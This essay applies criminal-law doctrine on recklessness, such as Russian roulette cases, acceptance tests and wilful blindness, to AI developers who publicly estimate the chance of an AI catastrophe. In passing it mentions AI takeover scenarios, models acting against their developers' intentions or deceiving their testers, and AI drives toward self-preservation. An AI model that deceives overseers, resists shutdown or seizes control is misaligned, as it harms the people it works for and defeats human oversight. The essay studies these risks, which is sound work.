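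### Would he have fired if he had known?

Alan Michaels proposed a test that seems to need less guesswork about feelings. In *Defining Unintended Murder* (Columbia Law Review, 1985), he looked for a principled line between reckless murder and manslaughter. He developed the idea in *Acceptance: The Missing Mental State* (1998). As he uses the term, a person accepts a harm if he is aware of the risk and would have acted the same way had he been certain the harm would follow.

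Suppose a landlord sets fire to his building for the insurance money while a tenant may be asleep upstairs. He would be glad to learn that she was out. If he would have set the fire even knowing that she was inside and would die, he is as willing to kill as a knowing killer and is only less sure of the result. If that knowledge would have stopped him, he was reckless with her life but not willing to kill her for the money. Michaels would treat him like a knowing killer only in the first case. Placani and Broadhead reason similarly about Devin when they consider what he would have done with a better chemical.

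The German jurist Reinhard Frank had proposed much the same test in 1890, and his colleagues found a problem with it. In an example the lawyer Lacmann published in 1911, a man at a fair bets that he can shoot a glass ball out of a girl's hand without hurting her. He knows that he may well hit her. Hitting her would lose him the bet, so he would never fire if he were certain to hit her. Under Frank's test, he has not accepted her injury, even though he was ready to risk it for a bet.

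The player has the same defence, since most players would put the gun down if they knew that the cartridge was under the hammer. Malone presumably would not have shot William Long if he had been sure that the revolver would fire, and Roe's distress suggests the same about him. So a test for reckless murder that accepted this defence would probably clear the people whom American judges use to explain the crime. It would also clear a man who was willing to fire with five of the six chambers loaded, as long as he would not have fired with all six loaded.

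A defender of the test could accept that the player is guilty only of manslaughter, as Judge Bellacosa thought Roe was. A good theory might show that some of the stock examples are wrong, but giving up this one would be a major concession.

We could also change the question. Telling the player that the chamber is loaded makes the death certain, but it also ruins his game. To find out how much he values a stranger's life, we could instead imagine that the game goes ahead as usual and that someone he will never meet is certain to die as a result. A player who would still play accepts the death. Many real players would surely refuse, though, so this approach works for only part of the standard case.

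Under Frank's second formula, a person accepts a result if his attitude is that he will act whatever happens. This covers the Russian roulette player, but it also seems to cover every driver who knowingly takes a bend too fast. If it does, acceptance no longer separates murder from manslaughter.

If the player repeated the game with a new stranger every night for thirty nights, the chance that nobody would die would be (5/6)^30, or about 0.4 per cent. Anyone willing to do that accepts a death almost as surely as the first landlord does, though this isn't true of a man who plays once and would never play again.

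The most promising reply is that acceptance is only one of the ways a risk-taker can be guilty of murder. Someone who would have acted even if he were certain to kill belongs with knowing killers, but someone who would have stopped may belong there too if the risk he took was large and pointless enough. This keeps what is persuasive in Michaels's idea but gives up a single clear test for murder.

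Any version would be hard for courts to apply. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told jurors that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" and see his intent. Under Michaels's test, jurors would also have to work out what the defendant would have done in a situation that never arose, which even the defendant may not know.

### How many cartridges would stop him?

Gregory Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* (Yale Law Journal, 2022) connects the Code with the theory that people are blameworthy to the extent that they respond badly to moral reasons. The two don't obviously fit, because the Code grades people by what they believed and wanted rather than by how well they weighed those beliefs and desires.

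On one account, purpose, knowledge and recklessness can be compared by how badly a person responds to the chance of killing someone. That chance is a reason not to act, and the reason gets stronger as the chance goes up. A person who disregards a near certainty therefore ignores a stronger reason than one who disregards a one-in-six chance. A person who acts in order to kill goes further by treating a reason against the act as a reason for it. This supports the Code's ranking of purpose, knowledge and recklessness as a rough guide. However, the Russian roulette player's reason for firing is so weak that he may have responded worse than some people who act with knowledge.

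Michaels's question now looks like one point on a longer scale. We can also ask whether the player would still fire with two, three or five cartridges, and whether a word from a friend or ten dollars would have stopped him. A player who would refuse to fire with two cartridges has some regard for the stranger's life, though far too little. One who would fire with five has hardly any, even if he would refuse with six. As with the Code, no particular number marks the boundary of murder.

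### Attacking and endangering

All of these theories can bring the player's blameworthiness closer to the assassin's. Antony Duff, a British philosopher of criminal law, wants to preserve more of a difference. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), he distinguishes attacking people from endangering them. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would count as failure. If the hammer clicks on an empty chamber, the assassin has failed and will probably pull the trigger again, while the player has got what he wanted. Duff thinks the difference is moral, because an attacker directs his action at the harm and so shows hostility to the victim, whereas someone who merely endangers people shows that he does not care about them enough.

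It is less clear that hostility is always worse than indifference. The assassin may have a grievance against one man, while the player would aim at anybody. The two attitudes may also overlap. Placani and Broadhead say that Devin shows at least indifference to Angel's interests, and at worst contempt. We can accept Duff's distinction and still think that some ways of endangering people are as bad as some attacks.

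The victim has a complaint whether the harm was risked or intended. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) discuss a friend who plays Russian roulette on you while you are asleep. The gun does not fire, and you never find out. They survey several accounts of how the friend could wrong you without harming you: by exposing you to a danger you could not control, taking your life in his hands, claiming an authority over it that he does not have, or reducing your safe options. They argue that he dominated you, because your safety depended on his will and he could do as he liked without answering to anyone.

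These complaints apply to the hopeful player as much as to the assassin. But they do not determine how much blame either deserves, because Maheshwari and Nyholm allow that people can impose dominating risks through mere negligence.

Russian roulette is an awkward case for Duff's distinction because the danger is part of what the player wants. If he learned afterwards that the cartridge was a dummy, he would feel cheated. He wanted the stranger to be in danger of dying, though not to die, and to that extent he attacked the stranger's safety. This may also explain why the gunman with Smith's pile of revolvers seems so much worse than a driver who creates the same risk on the way to get ice cream. The driver would enjoy the ice cream just as much if the drive were perfectly safe, while the gunman's fun depends on the chance of killing someone.

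AI developers differ from the Russian roulette player in this respect. They would be delighted if a superintelligence turned out to be harmless, and they would still have everything they wanted from it. In Duff's terms, they endanger people without attacking even their safety. This difference counts in their favor, but it does not acquit them, because the landlord would also have been glad to find the building empty.

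### A developer who hopes for the best

The head of an AI company might acknowledge a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, sincerely hope that it will not happen, and go ahead anyway.

For Alexander and Ferzan, his hope makes no difference. They would ask whether his reasons, as he understood them, justified a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. However much or little he cares about the people at risk, he is culpable if those reasons did not justify it and not culpable if they did.

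Under Michaels's test, he would almost certainly not rank with knowing killers, because hardly anyone who wants to be rich, admired or useful would build a machine that he knew would kill everyone, himself included. That seems too generous. The same man might well launch a product that he knew would kill a few hundred people. He would then have accepted those deaths, and if the product's benefits did not justify them, he would rank with knowing killers. Strangely, he could be judged more harshly for risking hundreds of lives than for risking eight billion, because extinction would also destroy everything he was working for.

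We learn more by asking how high the risk would have to be for the developer to stop. A developer who continues at a 10 per cent risk but would stop at 15 is responding to the danger, though perhaps not well enough. One who would continue at 10, 30 or 60 per cent is hardly responding to it, unless he is right that someone else would build the same thing and his choice changes nothing.

On Simons's view, hope is some evidence of concern, but weak evidence when it requires no sacrifice. The Russian roulette player also hopes for a good outcome. It would be more telling to know what the developer was willing to give up to make a good outcome more likely, including the time and money needed to find out how dangerous his system is. Ordinary people seem to judge others in this way. *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility* reports experiments in which participants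 considered people who had failed to find out something important. The results suggest that participants inferred little concern for others when finding out would have required little sacrifice and helped others a lot, but could not draw that conclusion when it would have required a great sacrifice.

This matters most for a developer who says there is no danger. If he believes it, Alexander and Ferzan have to clear him of recklessness. Simons does not, because a person can overlook a danger by not caring enough to look. *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* illustrates the difference with Dense-Norm, an imaginary man who has never considered whether his actions affect the climate. If he is merely dense, he may well start asking questions once he learns of a possible link. If he is thoroughly self-centred, he will carry on as before, and his ignorance may reflect a lack of good will.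 Placani and Broadhead also allow that a mistaken belief can itself be blameworthy, for instance when the correct information was widely available. A developer who has read the warnings about AI and dismissed them without much thought cannot claim that the question never came up.

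## What developers know and have said about the danger

To convict someone of recklessness, a prosecutor has to show that the defendant knew about the risk when he took it. Malone said he didn't expect the gun to fire, so the jury had to decide whether to believe him. Some AI developers have made this knowledge easier to prove by publicly stating a probability of catastrophe.

Developers can show that they know about a danger without estimating its probability. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Neither man could easily claim later that the possibility had never occurred to him. But the statement doesn't show whether they thought the chance was one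 in a thousand or one in three, and the size of the risk a person knows about helps to distinguish murder from manslaughter.

### Reading a stated probability

Amodei gave his best-known estimate of the danger from AI on 17 September 2025, when an interviewer at a conference in Washington asked for his "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 per cent chance that they go "really, really well". He did not say what would count as going badly or give a timeframe.

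Things could go very badly without anyone dying. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use "doom" only for extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Amodei's two figures add up to 100, which leaves no room for a mixed outcome and suggests that he was giving a rough impression. Russell's list of the chief executives' estimates of *extinction* included 25 per cent. If he had Amodei in mind, he made the admission sound more specific than it was. The difference would matter in court, because murder and reckless endangerment both concern death or serious injury.

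Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the odds of that within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger did not say whose AI would be responsible, so his estimate is not an admission that Anthropic's would be. But he added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which connects the danger more closely to his own employer.

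It is less clear whether Hubinger's estimate was conditional. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, presents it as the risk without proper safeguards, while Axios reports no such condition. If Maxwell is right, Hubinger's overall estimate could be lower, depending on how likely he thinks proper safeguards are.

Elon Musk, whose AI company released Grok-4 in July 2025, has put the risk as high as 20 per cent. He said that month that AI would most likely be good, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, and would at least like to be alive to see it. In South Africa, a person who foresees a death and reconciles himself to it has the intent required for murder. Musk's words are close to that test, but they are weak evidence of such intent because he may only have meant that he had come to terms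 with something he couldn't prevent.

The fullest set of estimates comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI. In September 2026 he joined the board of its nonprofit foundation and the committee that oversees safety. The foundation made him only a non-voting observer on the operating company's board, so his opinions are not evidence of what the company's executives believe.

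*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) puts the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. These figures imply an average risk of about 6 per cent in each of the two later years, so Christiano expected the danger to grow. He described the numbers as his subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

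Two months later Christiano gave a series of lectures in Toronto, and Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless*. He defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do today, and nobody can stop them. He thought a takeover within three years would be "something like a coin flip" if companies developed AI as quickly as possible. Then, on a podcast that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he described the risk over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said it would be significantly higher than 10 per cent if developers went at full speed without precautions that slowed them down.

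Constantin (2026) reports this, but the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is more definite than the remark. Measured by ratio, any figure above about 3 per cent is closer to 10 than to 1, so the remark is consistent even with the 4 per cent he gave in September. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, so he had probably become more worried, but the remark doesn't show by how much.

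Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, wrongly attributes another figure to Christiano, a 20 per cent chance of being "dead or enslaved" within a year. Dellinger (2026) reported in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* that the figure came from Buck Shlegeris, the head of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Shlegeris's estimate also included people whose normal lives would end because of collateral damage such as a major war. Veiga similarly credits a 10 per cent estimate to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, but other outlets attribute it to Hubinger. These mistakes matter more here than in a general debate about AI, because recklessness depends on what a particular person believed.

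| Speaker | Date | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | By June 2025 | AI destroys humanity | Not stated | None stated | Up to 20% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | 17 September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | None stated | 25% | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | 8 September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Reports differ | Over 10% | Axios |
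| Paul Christiano | 9 September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | All things considered | 4%; 15% | Christiano |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | 3 years | Fastest possible development | About 50% | Wells |
| Paul Christiano | 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | None stated | "More like" 10% than 1% | Patel |
| Paul Christiano | 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | Full speed, no precautions that slow it | "Significantly more than" 10% | Patel |

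One person can give both 15 per cent and 50 per cent as the chance of a takeover in the same three years because the first figure is the overall chance and the second assumes the fastest path. Together, the figures imply that the fastest path is no more than 30 per cent likely. The rest of the probability goes to futures in which governments or companies slow down. This calculation treats the September and November figures as one set of beliefs, which is only roughly right.

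The conditional figure is often better for judging a developer, because it concerns what he chooses to do. A driver who runs red lights might put his chance of a crash at only 5 per cent because he expects everyone else to brake, but he doesn't deserve credit for their braking. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, reasoned a little like this driver in a podcast interview that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes. He called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", but was optimistic because he thought humanity would be more likely to rally against the danger as it grew.

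Christiano's remarks to Patel can also be used to estimate the risk of developing AI at full speed. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and by Patel's account he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control it. If a company had one approach with exactly even odds, the chance of building a superintelligence and losing control of it would be 1/3 × 1/2, or one in six, which is the risk in Russian roulette. Christiano did not do this calculation himself, and several approaches together might do better than one. The risk of death should also be lower than the risk of a takeover, since he thought it "reasonably likely", not certain, that many people would die in one.

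Researchers outside this small group worry too. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent saw a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group of respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. The second question covers only some of the ways the outcome in the first could happen, so its probability cannot be higher, and the wording must have affected the answers considerably. The survey also predates most of what current systems can do. Still, depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a one-in-ten chance. An executive who claimed that nobody serious had raised the danger would contradict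 a large part of his own field.

### Low risk now, high risk later

Companies also publish formal assessments, which are much calmer in tone. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models would act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Hubinger was one of the two internal reviewers.

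In a report of 14 August 2026 covering the period up to 15 July, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The evaluation group METR later agreed with the rating, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do more harm. Within four weeks of the report, Hubinger was publicly putting the chance of everyone dying at more than 10 per cent.

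His estimate was consistent with the report. The report rated one company's existing models, while his estimate covered everything that anyone might build in the next ten years, and Maxwell notes that he called the current risks low. Similarly, an engineer whose company is tunnelling towards an underground lake, without knowing where it is, can report that today's blasting is safe and also believe there is a one-in-ten chance that the tunnel will flood the valley before it is finished.

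How this affects the charge depends on the company's plans. If the manager means to stop and survey the rock before going much further, a safe day's digging is no more than a safe day's digging. If he means to reach the other side whatever the engineer finds, each safe day is a step in a dangerous project, and he can't defend the project by pointing out that each day was safe. Russian roulette has no equivalent, because the player makes one decision and learns nothing until the hammer falls. This difference helps a developer for now, because he still has time to stop, but it will count against him if the signs get worse and he carries on.

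A developer may have less time than the tunneller. Christiano argues that once AI systems can do all of AI research themselves, six months might bring more algorithmic progress than the last nine years or so. He also told Patel that companies' risk assessments are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. If he is right, a "low" risk rating in July is weak evidence that the risk will still be low the following spring.

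"Low" is also imprecise. A risk assessor might use it for a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The Alaska judges used the same figure for a drunk driver who could still be guilty of manslaughter, even though he was endangering far fewer people.

### Whether they mean it

Hubinger was writing in support of Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Coxon wrote in his resignation post that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes the post, which drew more than 110 million views. A reporter who had interviewed Coxon said on a programme carried by TPT, a public television station, that he had moved to Anthropic only a few months before he resigned, attracted by its reputation for safety.

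Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon believed Anthropic was racing to get there first because it saw itself as the only responsible lab. Coxon did not accuse the company of doubting the danger. This account would help a prosecutor by suggesting that people at Anthropic take the risk seriously, but it would also weaken the comparison to Russian roulette, because the motive it describes is quite unlike the thrill of a game.

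Many readers suspected that the warnings were a sales pitch. Axios describes a common view that Hubinger's post was deliberate "fear marketing", published weeks before a share offering that might value Anthropic at two trillion dollars. Warning that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful, which appeals to investors. Dellinger suggests another motive, since some of the researchers who give these warnings work for nonprofits, and urgency helps with fundraising. Wilkins asks why people like Christiano, if they truly believed that their company's products could wipe out humanity, wouldn't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls".

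What Hubinger wrote is hard to explain as marketing. A company might advertise that its product is dangerously capable, but it would have less reason to announce that it has no plan for controlling it. Coxon's statements are even harder to explain this way, since he was attacking the company and leaving it. This doesn't prove that every executive who has given a number believed it, and a chief executive raising money has more reason to distort the truth than a researcher does.

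An executive who told the public that the chance of catastrophe was 20 per cent because it sounded impressive, while privately thinking it was one in a million, would not be consciously disregarding a 20 per cent risk. He would resemble a man who waves a revolver he believes is empty and shouts that it is loaded. If it goes off, the man has been stupid and has told a frightening lie, but he did not knowingly gamble at those odds. Anyone who dismisses the warnings as hype is therefore giving the developers a defence to the charge of Russian roulette, though an embarrassing one, because the executive would have to persuade jurors that he had lied to the public.

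An executive might also understate the risk, saying 10 per cent because it sounds tolerable when he privately believes it is 40. His statement would then make him seem less aware of the danger, and less guilty, than he is.

Wilkins's argument from behaviour is weaker than it looks, because continuing to work doesn't show which of several attitudes a person has. Someone who says he expects a catastrophe and keeps working may not believe what he says. He may also believe it and not care enough, which is what the critics allege, or he may think he can do more good from the inside. Christiano gave the last of these as his reason for joining OpenAI's board, in the same statement in which he said that the industry was not on track to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

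Another objection is that the numbers may not mean anything. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that a percentage implies expertise nobody has, since nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who gives 10 to 20 per cent himself, calls such figures "gut feeling". It is hard to say whether a credence of this kind resembles the odds on a revolver, but a person can be aware of a danger without good evidence for it. For example, a man who shoots through a door despite a strong hunch that someone is standing behind it is aware of the danger.

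### The candour problem

Suppose Ruth and Martin run rival AI companies, build equally dangerous systems and read the same research. Ruth tells a newspaper that her work has a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction, while Martin tells it that the idea is science fiction. If both systems then kill people, the prosecutor's best evidence that Ruth knew the risk will be her interview, while Martin can use his to begin arguing that he did not.

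A test that depends on what people believed seems perverse, because it appears to condemn the developer who admits a risk while sparing the one who denies it. Any competent lawyer who noticed this would tell executives to stop giving estimates and researchers to stop writing them down, and the public would lose some of its best information about the danger. In the week of Hubinger's post, Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was convening senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Such warnings would probably have less force if they came only from outsiders.

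If Martin is lying, he is just as reckless as Ruth under the subjective test. His lie only makes that harder to prove, and his emails or colleagues may still expose it. Any blame Ruth deserves is for going ahead, not for what she said in her interview.

But Martin may believe what he says. Yann LeCun, the founder of the AI company AMI Labs, regards any estimate as a wild guess and thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". If a developer with that opinion has looked at the arguments and honestly rejects them, he is not disregarding a risk that he sees. Under the Model Penal Code he is at most negligent, and only if his opinion is unreasonable. This seems right, because a person who thinks carefully and gets the answer wrong has treated other people better than one who thinks the danger is real and accepts it on their behalf.

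### Wilful blindness and convenient beliefs

The more troubling Martin is one who believes there is no danger because he took care not to find out. American courts apply the doctrine of wilful blindness to some people like him, treating them as if they knew the fact they deliberately avoided learning. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check its own product for patent infringement without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact very probably exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company had done both. The case was civil, but the Court took the rule from criminal law.

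An AI executive would be wilfully blind if he suspected that his newest model was deceiving its testers and cancelled the test that would confirm it. The doctrine fits the larger danger less well, because the claim that superintelligence will kill everyone is a prediction, whereas someone could discover today whether a model deceives its testers. Wilful blindness is also somewhat redundant as a way to prove recklessness. Martin can deliberately avoid the truth only if he already suspects it, and a person who suspects that a serious danger is probable is aware of a substantial risk. The doctrine mainly helps a prosecutor prove knowledge, which is a higher grade of fault than recklessness.

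People can talk themselves out of suspecting a danger. The English philosopher W. K. Clifford described such a case in 1877. A shipowner is about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. He doubts that it is seaworthy, and repairs would be expensive. He tells himself that the ship has survived many voyages and that Providence will protect the families on board, until he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held that the man was guilty of those deaths because he came to his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. He also thought the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

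On the day the ship sails, the owner is not consciously disregarding anything. We can still blame him for sending it out, because he had doubts earlier and chose to silence them. Philosophers call this tracing, and it works well here because he knew what was at stake when he silenced his doubts. It works less well when the original fault was small. The American philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, having neglected to read the journal that warned against this. Skipping a journal is a minor lapse, and it is not obvious that it makes the doctor fully to blame for the child's blindness.

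The earlier fault is rarely so small for the head of an AI company. He has heard the warnings from his own industry, he can pay for tests, and he stands to make a fortune if the answer is reassuring. His denial deserves respect if he has put the strongest objections to his critics, commissioned work that might prove him wrong and published what it found. If he has done none of this, his confidence looks more like the shipowner's. A jury under the Code would still have to acquit him of recklessness if it thought he was sincere and could find no earlier moment of doubt, but an acquittal would not oblige us to think well of him.

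### What honesty is worth

None of these replies removes the harm of discouraging people like Ruth from speaking. Aviation regulators have faced a similar problem. In the United States, a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation to a confidential system that NASA runs can usually avoid a penalty, because the authorities would rather hear about the mistake. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

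Ruth is announcing a risk that she intends to keep taking, not reporting a past mistake. A rule that excused her for disclosing it would let any developer gain immunity by giving an interview. It makes more sense to give her credit for what her honesty allows others to do. She helps protect the people she endangers if she publishes her evidence early enough for regulators to act and accepts the limits they set. Giving the number tells those people more about the danger, but it doesn't make them safer if nothing else changes.

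Christiano wrote that people should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Deciding how much to blame someone still requires asking what he believed. But Christiano's standard is better than belief for deciding whose work to stop, because it would treat Ruth and Martin alike and would not depend on either of them telling the truth.

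## How large the risk is: known odds and expert guesses

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court did not explain how it arrived at 60 per cent in Malone's case, but the figure is easy to reconstruct. The judges described a revolver with five chambers. If the single cartridge was equally likely to be in any of them, and the cylinder moved on by one chamber at each pull, three pulls would try three of the five chambers, so the chance of a shot was 3/5, or 60 per cent. If Malone had spun the cylinder again before each pull, the chance of at least one shot would have been 1 − (4/5)³, or 48.8 per cent. One pull of a six-chamber revolver, the version most people have in mind, carries a risk of 16.7 per cent, less than a third of the court's figure for Malone, the most cited Russian roulette murder.

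Malone said he had loaded the chamber just to the right of the firing pin, which fits neither calculation. If the gun worked normally, that cartridge would have reached the hammer on the first pull or, if the cylinder turned the other way, on the fourth. It fired on the third, so either he was wrong about where he had put it or the cylinder had moved since. The cartridge was in a definite place before he touched the trigger, and sixty per cent measures how much a person could know about that place. Anyone who knew only that one chamber in five was loaded would have to give the same figure, but people estimating the risk from AI have nothing comparable to make them agree.

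### Whether murder requires a minimum probability

California comes closest to setting a minimum level of risk. Under *People v. Phillips* (1966), someone who doesn't intend to kill can still commit murder if he deliberately does something whose natural consequences are dangerous to life, knowing of the danger and disregarding it. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), about a woman whose dogs had killed a neighbour, the state's Supreme Court took "dangerous to life" to mean that the act involves a "high degree of probability" of death.

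Liu (2023), in *People v. Reyes*, applied this test to a fifteen-year-old who had cycled with fellow gang members, one of them armed, to the edge of a rival gang's territory. One of the others shot a passing driver. Liu accepted that the ride might well have led to a confrontation in which somebody could have died, but concluded that this did not make death highly probable. The court reversed the ruling that had left the boy's murder conviction in place.

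The Californian judges probably used "high degree of probability" to mean high compared with the risks of ordinary life, so a one-in-six chance could qualify even though it does not sound high. They cannot have meant a high percentage, because in *People v. Watson* (1981) they reinstated murder charges against a drunk driver who had killed two people, and very few drunk drives kill anyone, even fast ones.

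Under the Californian test, the act must in fact carry a high probability of death, but the defendant need only know that he is endangering life. An AI developer's estimate of a 10 per cent risk would help to prove that he knew. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the project really was that dangerous, using expert witnesses who disagree.

Australian judges have argued about the numbers more openly. *R v Crabbe* (1985) concerned a man who drove a truck into a motel bar near Ayers Rock and killed five people. The High Court held that a person who does not mean to kill or seriously injure anyone is guilty of murder only if he knows that death or serious injury is probable, not just possible.

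A year later, in *Boughey v. The Queen* (1986), a Hobart doctor asked the same court, the High Court of Australia, to turn "probable" into a number. He had killed the woman he lived with by pressing on the arteries in her neck, which he described as a sexual technique. Tasmania's criminal code required that death be "likely", and his lawyers argued that this meant a chance of more than 50 per cent. Three of the five judges rejected the argument. They held that "likely" meant a substantial chance, "real and not remote", whether it was above or below 50 per cent. They pointed out that someone about to do a dangerous thing seldom calculates the odds, and that it would be unrealistic to make jurors convert what he knew into mathematics.

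Justice Brennan dissented. He wrote that expecting a likely death is comparable to intending to kill, but that seeing a good chance of death is only appreciating a risk. A roulette player expects the gun not to fire. Cato (1990), in *Foresight of Murder and Complicity in Unlawful Joint Enterprises Where Death Results*, sides with Brennan and quotes an earlier High Court judge, who thought a man who takes a chance on an unlikely death much less blameworthy than one who foresees a probable death and goes ahead. If Brennan and Cato are right, a death caused by a single pull of a six-chamber revolver is manslaughter rather than murder, and so is one caused by a gamble on AI with a 10 per cent risk.

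The majority in *Boughey* were interpreting Tasmania's code, and they left open whether a judge should ever give jurors a percentage in a common-law murder trial. Victorian courts, which still apply the common law of murder, have declined to give one. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Definitions of recklessness* explains that a "probable" result need not be more likely than not. It cites *R v Faure* (1999), a Russian roulette case in which the state's Court of Appeal refused to treat probability as a matter of odds or percentages.

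A one-in-ten chance could pass as "real and not remote", but it is hard to call it "probable" in everyday English. The model directions in Queensland Courts' *Unlawful killing* (2020) require that the defendant actually knew death would probably result, and define "probable" only as "likely". A developer on trial there would say he had foreseen extinction only as a possibility, and some juries would accept that. Since the size of a risk and the reasons for running it are judged together, a probability that would be tolerable with one life at stake may be reckless with eight billion.

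### A cylinder and a credence

A revolver has a known physical chance of firing, but a developer who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent is reporting a credence, and well-informed people's credences about AI differ enormously. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compares Yampolskiy's 99 per cent with LeCun's figure of roughly zero. Physical theory could settle whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but no physical theory can settle this disagreement about AI.

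A single survey can suggest very different odds depending on whether one uses the median or the mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, the question with a median answer of 5 per cent had a mean of 16.2 per cent. The median is equivalent to one loaded chamber in a revolver with twenty. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures, and it is close to the one-in-six odds of Russian roulette. People who attended a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 per cent before it started, but they had chosen to come.

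Some of the disagreement comes from differences in timeframe and assumptions, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also points out, but Field's own survey suggests that the rest comes from different beliefs about AI itself. He questioned 111 people with training or experience in AI and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people can always switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation. The least worried were also the least familiar with safety research. Of the whole sample, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue them by the same means, such as staying switched on.

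The unworried might worry more if they read more, or they may have read little because they find the risk far-fetched. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so his results are better evidence that the two camps exist than of how big they are.

A developer accused of recklessness could argue that he knew only that people disagreed about whether there was a substantial risk. Stark (2019) would give him a further defence. *The Reasonableness in Recklessness* argues that a person is reckless only if he *reasonably* believes that he is exposing others to a risk of harm. On this view, a developer's belief that the risk was 10 per cent would not normally make him reckless if it was only a hunch. He could add that expert opinion is also a weak basis for an estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk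 Management* (2026) accepts that assessors may have to rely on expert opinion where there is little historical data, but warns that its limits for frontier AI remain underexplored.

The prosecutor answers that a man who fires a revolver at somebody without knowing how many rounds it holds is no better than a man who knows it holds one. If someone else loaded the revolver and, for all the shooter knows, it is equally likely to hold any number of rounds from none to six, his chance of firing a live round is the average of 0/6, 1/6 and so on up to 6/6, which is 50 per cent. He doesn't know the physical chance, but he is taking a much bigger gamble than someone playing ordinary Russian roulette, and he could have opened the cylinder and looked.

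This answer holds only if there is some reason to think the gun may be loaded. A person who switches on a toaster isn't reckless merely because he can't prove that it won't cause a catastrophe.

Disagreement among experts about AI is itself some reason not to treat the risk as negligible. Suppose a developer thinks the optimists are probably right that the risk is close to zero, but gives a one-in-twenty chance to the pessimists, who put it at 90 per cent. His overall estimate of the risk ought to be 1/20 × 90 per cent, or 4.5 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, he would have to be about 99 per cent sure that the pessimists are wrong. He might have good grounds for being so sure, and he shouldn't give weight to a frightening number just because someone has said it. But "the experts disagree" is a poor argument for dismissing the risk, because he still has to explain why he is so confident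 about which experts are mistaken.

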